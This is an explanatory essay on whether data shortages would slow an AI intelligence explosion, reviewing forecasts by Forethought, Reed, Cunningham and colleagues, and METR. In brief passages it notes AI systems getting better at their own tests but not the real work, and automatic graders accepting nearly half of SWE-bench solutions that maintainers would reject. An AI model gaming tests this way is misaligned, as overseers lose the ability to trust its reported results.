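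There is little independent evidence to check these numbers against. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found only "minimal existing estimates" of what AI companies spend on data. Transformer puts outside spending at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. Forethought cites reported annual revenues of about $2 billion for Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, and about $1 billion for its competitor Surge AI. Forethought warns that these figures include revenue from unskilled work and from customers other than AI developers. An estimate of $7 billion is believable, but the 2030 figure is mostly a guess about demand.

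High spending on data would show that data is valuable, but it wouldn't show that data limits how fast AI progresses. willdepue's conclusion also depends on models continuing to need about as many examples to learn as they do now. He recommends assuming this because progress on data efficiency is slow and unpredictable. If a new method needed a tenth as many examples, the same budget could cover roughly ten times as many jobs.

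### Learning only from deployment

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that much of the data can't be bought in advance at any price. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed thinks that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at their own tests but not much better at anything else. He admits that his claims are bold and often flippant, but the argument behind them is serious.

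Reed starts from the observation that AI systems get good at what they can practise. Programming is unusual because the code on the web is the work itself. For most other jobs, the web has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Like willdepue, he argues that greater sample efficiency can't replace data that doesn't exist.

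Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice can't fill the gap. First, a system without access to the real job can't tell whether its performance is improving. Second, automatic checks can mislead, even in programming. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test.

Reed's second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some facts don't exist until people act. For example, a company finds out what customers will pay for a new product by offering it to them, and a simulator can't provide that information before they have made their choices. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will come only after AI systems have worked in those fields for some time.

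The Hayekian argument is sound for facts of this kind, which resemble patients' responses to an untested drug. But Reed exaggerates how often there is no relevant data. New employees also start with descriptions, advice and experience of other tasks, and most become competent after a few months of practice. An AI system that learned as efficiently could do the same. Reed replies that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to develop such a system, because otherwise they couldn't tell which of two methods learns better.

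### Do learning methods transfer?

Forethought disagrees, distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method produced networks that mastered each game. The transformer was designed for language and later worked for images, sound and robot control. AI systems in a data centre could therefore develop learning methods on one set of digital tasks, test them on very different ones, such as accounting software or a video game, and keep those that transfer. Similarly, people can learn abstract mathematics even though human brains weren't selected for it.

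This is a good answer to the claim that developers would need examples from every job before they could find a better method. But AlphaZero and transformers show only that a method can work in a new field with plenty of data or feedback, and Forethought needs to show that it can work with little. AlphaZero had exact rules and an enormous number of practice games for each game it learned, and transformers usually train on very large datasets in each new field.

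Forethought expects AI to match or beat human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion. The measured savings from reusing text cover only a small part of the gap between models and people, so this forecast depends on methods that nobody has found yet. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient training has become so far. It suggests several other routes, including models that keep learning from what they have read and done without changing their parameters.

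If such a method existed, collecting the data could be quick. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. That would produce 4,000 months of recordings per job, or about 330 years, which Forethought rounds to 300. But no one's recordings would cover more than four months of work. They would show the beginnings of many two-year projects and the middles or ends of others, but they would never show both a decision made in a project's first month and its result in the twentieth.

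Several people who spoke to Transformer doubt that recording would be so easy. Reed thinks that even if every employee at a company such as TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera and explained what they were doing, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and that their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects many such delays to add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, says recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for present methods. His company also needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited.

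McIntyre's evidence is about current methods, which Forethought expects AI to replace. Self-driving cars, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have studied, are a harder case to dismiss. Developers used a cycle of practice and improvement like AlphaZero's, but it took decades instead of hours because safety and practical problems limited the speed of each round. A more efficient learner would need fewer rounds but would still have to wait for the results of each one.

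Companies may also refuse to hand over their data. Forethought considers this a bigger uncertainty than the recording and illustrates it with three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, each earning $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the missing ingredient and takes $4. The other two are left with $1 between them, half what they earned before. Even if all three sell and share the $9 equally, each gets $3, less than the $4 it could have made by being the only one to refuse.

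Forethought thinks AI companies can avoid much of this problem by training a separate system for each customer and never using that customer's data elsewhere. Once one firm in a competitive industry accepts this arrangement, its rivals will find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the explosion.

### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

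All of this assumes the explosion happens. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the point at which AI matches human researchers, especially if skills learned by reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly. After that, it expects two data problems to slow progress.

One limit on data quality is the skill of the best human experts, since beyond that level there is no one better to copy. Below that limit, developers can improve their data by finding or buying better examples. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build example financial models.

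Beyond the level that copying experts can reach, a model might work on a problem for a long time so that its successor can learn from the result, or it might design harder problems along with ways to check the answers. Forethought thinks this will work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but both methods take more effort and computing power than copying an expert.

The other problem, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax, is that models have little material to learn from when a technique is new. Today's models learned about the transformer mainly from a vast number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, rather than from the paper that introduced it. If AI systems invent a replacement, none of that material will exist for it. A system could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on new ones it invents.

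An AI system could write its own tutorials, but an inefficient learner would need more than a few papers, and models often learn less from generated text than from human-written text. Developers might instead avoid promising techniques that their models haven't learned well, which would also slow progress.

Forethought would be surprised if the data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It also argues that these problems wouldn't stop progress from speeding up, because they would make every step harder by about the same amount.

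### When would extra costs stop the acceleration?

Suppose that, if data were no problem, each advance in AI would take two-thirds as long as the one before, with the first three taking 12, 8 and 5.3 months. The table shows how different data problems would change these times, in months.

| Effect of the data problem | First | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 35 |
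| Every advance takes 50% longer | 18 | 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 53 |
| The surcharge compounds by 50% each time | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 180 |
| Every advance needs an extra six-month wait | 18 | 14 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 95 |

The second row illustrates Forethought's argument. Every advance takes longer, but each is still faster than the last. In the third row, the time is multiplied by 1.5 for the first advance, 2.25 for the second and 3.375 for the third, which exactly cancels the acceleration.

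More generally, if each advance would normally take a fraction q of the time of the one before, and the multiplier grows by a factor s each time, progress speeds up only if q × s is less than 1. If q is two-thirds, s must be below 1.5. In Forethought's example, two stages take four months and one month without a data problem, or six months and 1.5 months with one. Here q is a quarter, so the multiplier would have to grow fourfold at each stage to stop the acceleration. The conclusion is therefore most secure if one already expects a very fast explosion.

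If requirements rose more slowly, with the multiplier growing by 20% at each advance, progress would keep accelerating, but ten advances would take 64 months instead of 35.

The paradigm tax seems most likely to rise for a while and then level off. The first new technique would be used alongside familiar ones that human writing explains well, while the fifth might be used mostly alongside other new ones. But this effect can't keep raising the tax once no useful human writing is left to lose. If having none would double the time an advance takes, and each advance makes half of the remaining material obsolete, the tax on three successive advances is 50%, 75% and 87.5%. The advances then take 18, 14 and 10 months, so progress still speeds up. Better sample efficiency would reduce the tax.

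The resources needed to exceed the human-quality ceiling depend on how hard it is for a system to produce data slightly better than its usual work. AlphaGo Zero is an encouraging example because it kept improving by learning from its own searches, without needing ever larger ones. But it could always use the rules of Go to score its games correctly. In a field where the checks are poor, a system might need more resources for each check as its work became harder for anyone to judge.

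A commenter on Forethought's article suggests that the acceleration may not even begin until AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency, because good judgement about which experiments to run has to keep up with a changing field, and each change brings only a few examples to learn from. In response to a similar objection, Forethought says that people would continue to do the parts of the research for which there is little data.

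For AI research, a surcharge that stays constant or levels off seems more likely than one that compounds forever, because developers can watch the work, run tests and repair weaknesses as they find them. The last row of the table better describes medicine and many other fields. More intelligence could shorten the thinking there, but if an experiment takes six months, each advance would still take at least that long. However, nobody has measured any of these surcharges, so the table shows what would stop an acceleration but not how likely that is.

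Some new algorithms help only when developers also train larger models on more data. Forethought says this could "very plausibly" block the explosion, but counts it as a shortage of compute. Forecasters often use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if r is above 1. If algorithms improved half as fast without growth in training compute, an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

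Forethought's label is reasonable, because extra data would be of little use without chips to train on it. But with that label, the claim that data bottlenecks won't prevent an explosion doesn't cover cases where progress requires both more data and more compute.

### Data in the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question with a model of the whole feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. Progress can accelerate without more staff or chips if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

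return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra ability from better algorithms

The first number is estimated at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Ability is measured on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the third number is about 6.5, meaning that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. The second number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

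The team compares this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, but they also think the benefit per point is rising. The result suggests progress was not yet self-sustaining, but gives little indication of how soon it might be.

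The calculation contains no number for data. In the fuller model, data is one of the inputs to AI ability, so a shortage would weaken the link between better algorithms and better AI. But nobody estimates how strongly AI ability depends on data.

As a rough example, suppose that half of the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency came from better data that people had produced and AI systems couldn't replace. The return to research would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold would double from about 15% to 31% per point. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues which concludes that most of this progress helps models make better use of the data they have. Developers may have to keep finding better data if Millidge is right, but data is unlikely to hold them back if Ho and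 colleagues are.

Data could also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data, which makes AI more capable. This would take longer than improving software, but willdepue expects progress to happen this way.

The model also allows for an acceleration that stays narrow, with AI systems becoming much better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms while a lack of data holds back their other skills. This is close to Reed's prediction. But Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from very few examples and then improve quickly at everything else, as Forethought predicts. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors say that the evidence for data or any other proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

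### What timeline models leave out

Models that forecast when AI will automate research usually treat data even more simply. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the most detailed, extrapolates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, then adjusts for changes in staff, computing power and AI's contribution to research. It implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, so data can never fall behind algorithms.

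Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model, doesn't fully trust this assumption. In December 2025, he moved his median forecast from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and data bottlenecks that it leaves out. He guessed that including data in the model would lengthen timelines "a bit", but didn't say how much of the year and a half was for data.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has no data term. Its inputs are human researchers, computing power and software efficiency. In the model, the share of research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software improve, whether or not anyone has data on the remaining tasks. The median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research by late 2032.

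This model could represent data shortages indirectly, as a slower rise along the curve. Kwa assumes that software must become 4.5 to 67 times as efficient to take automation from 50% to 73% of tasks. In his tests, making automation harder postponed the 99% mark to 2036 only when this factor exceeded 37. A moderate shortage that affected all tasks equally would therefore push his forecast dates back only slightly.

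A data shortage that made some tasks impossible to automate would do more damage. In Kwa's model, people do all the work that AI can't, so automating a share f of the tasks multiplies the effect of human labour by 1/(1 − f). At 99% automation the factor is 100, but if a lack of data kept automation at 90%, the factor would never exceed 10. The difference in research output would be smaller because labour has diminishing returns. Even with the largest exponent Kwa gives labour (0.35), factors of 100 and 10 would produce about 5 times and 2.2 times as much research output from the same computing power.

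*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth could become explosive within six years if AI fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation starts with that automation already in place, so the six years don't include any time developers would need to collect the data for it.
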